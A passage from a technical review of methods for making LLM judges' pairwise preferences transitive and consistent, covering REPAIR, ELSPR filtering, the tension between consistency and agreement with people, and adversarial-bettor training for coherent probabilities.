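| Model | Sets of five without a cycle | Same verdict in both orders | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 81.1% | 70.2% | 64.3% |
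| After training on noisy comparisons | 91.9% | 88.4% | 70.3% |
| After training on repaired comparisons | 95.4% | 91.2% | 70.1% |

REPAIR cut the share of sets with a cycle from 18.9% to 4.6%, but ordinary training on noisy labels alone cut it to 8.1%. The repaired dataset also contained about twice as many comparisons, so some of the further drop could come from the extra data. The 0.2-point difference in agreement with people is too small to show that REPAIR reduced agreement, since the test used only 200 cases.

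A trader could still exploit the improved judge. A set of five options that contains a cycle has between one and five cyclic triads out of ten, so a failure rate of 4.6% means that 0.46% to 2.3% of triads are cyclic. If that rate held for a list of 20 options, between 5 and 26 of the 1,140 triads would be cyclic, and a trader needs only one. Training would make a cycle take longer to find, but a trader could still find one. The judge's steadier verdicts might protect it more, because a trader can also profit from random answers.

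In *ELSPR*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) filtered a judge's verdicts before using them to train a smaller judge. They had Qwen2.5-Max, a large model from Alibaba, compare pairs of responses to AlpacaEval instructions in both orders, and they treated a verdict that changed with the order as a tie. They then looked for groups in which a chain of wins or ties leads from every response to every other. Within each group, they ranked the responses by number of wins and discarded the verdicts that disagreed with this ranking, which left about 80% of the data.

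Training on the filtered verdicts reduced their measure of non-transitivity from 64.28% to 50.50% and raised agreement with people by 0.6 percentage points. These percentages aren't directly comparable with the cycle rates in other studies because they count responses that belong to such groups, not cyclic triads. If a judge ranks seven responses correctly except that it calls each pair of neighbours a tie, the chain of ties connects all seven and the measure is 100%, although the verdicts contain no strict cycle. The improvement may therefore mean mainly that fewer verdicts changed with the order of the responses.

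The filter also can't detect a bias that the teacher applies consistently. If Qwen2.5-Max always preferred the longer answer, its verdicts would form a ranking with no cycles, and all of them would pass. *FairJudge* (2026) separately tries to reduce such biases toward features unrelated to content by training a judge on pairs of chosen and rejected judgments.

Some methods need no training. Wang and colleagues removed most of GPT-4o's recorded violations by combining its answers differently, without changing the answers themselves. Asking for a direct verdict instead of written reasoning does change the answers. When Liu, Guo and colleagues had ten models judge the coherence of summaries, reasoning lowered transitivity in all ten. For DeepSeek's chat model, it lowered the share of five-item sets without a cycle from 93.1% to 79.4% but raised agreement with people from 72.7% to 74.9%, so the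 more consistent setting was slightly less accurate.

### Consistent but wrong

A judge that ranks every text by length never produces a cycle, but its verdicts may be poor. Liu, Guo and colleagues argue that transitive judges produce better rankings when a sorting algorithm uses their verdicts. They point out that Phi-3-mini agreed with people slightly less often than GPT-3.5-Turbo but was more transitive, and that its rankings correlated slightly better with people's (0.339 against 0.335). But Mistral-7B, the second most transitive of the five models tested, produced by far the worst rankings, with a correlation of 0.277.

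Brocai and Becker found a similarly loose connection between transitivity and accuracy. Across their 12 combinations of judge and text collection, judges with fewer transitivity violations tended to rank the texts more accurately, but the correlation of 0.61 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Accuracy correlated much more strongly, at 0.90, with how often a judge kept its verdict when two texts of very different quality swapped order. In simulations where every judge agreed with people on exactly 60% of comparisons, the rankings got much worse as the errors moved from pairs close in quality to pairs far apart. Training that removes cycles among near-ties could therefore greatly improve a judge's transitivity score while barely improving its rankings.

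Training a model against a trader that tries to exploit its preferences would target exploitation directly. Dragonevskiy did this for probabilities, penalising a model for the profit an adversary could guarantee by betting against its answers. In tests on small models, this cut the profit from contradictions between a claim and its negation by two orders of magnitude. But half of the first runs ended with a model that gave uninformative answers. A model can't lose to such bets if it gives every claim and its negation a 50% chance, because its answers never conflict.

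Dragonevskiy then added a term that rewards calibration, meaning that claims given a 70% chance should turn out true about 70% of the time. The model met all the targets he had set in advance, with no loss of accuracy on the task. A further test without the adversary showed that the calibration term alone had reduced the profit from negations by a factor of about 2.4, and that the improvement across question formats came from the adversary. No comparable experiment has trained a judge against a trader who offers swaps around a preference cycle.

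The results were less reassuring for a 7-billion-parameter model. Its answers became almost perfectly consistent, but it was also almost completely certain about most of them, and Dragonevskiy attributes part of the consistency to this unjustified confidence. The training also did not correct factual errors. If a model gives a false claim a 99% chance and its negation 1%, no set of bets on the two guarantees a profit, but anyone who knows the claim is false can profit by selling the model, for 99 cents, a contract that pays one dollar if the claim is true.
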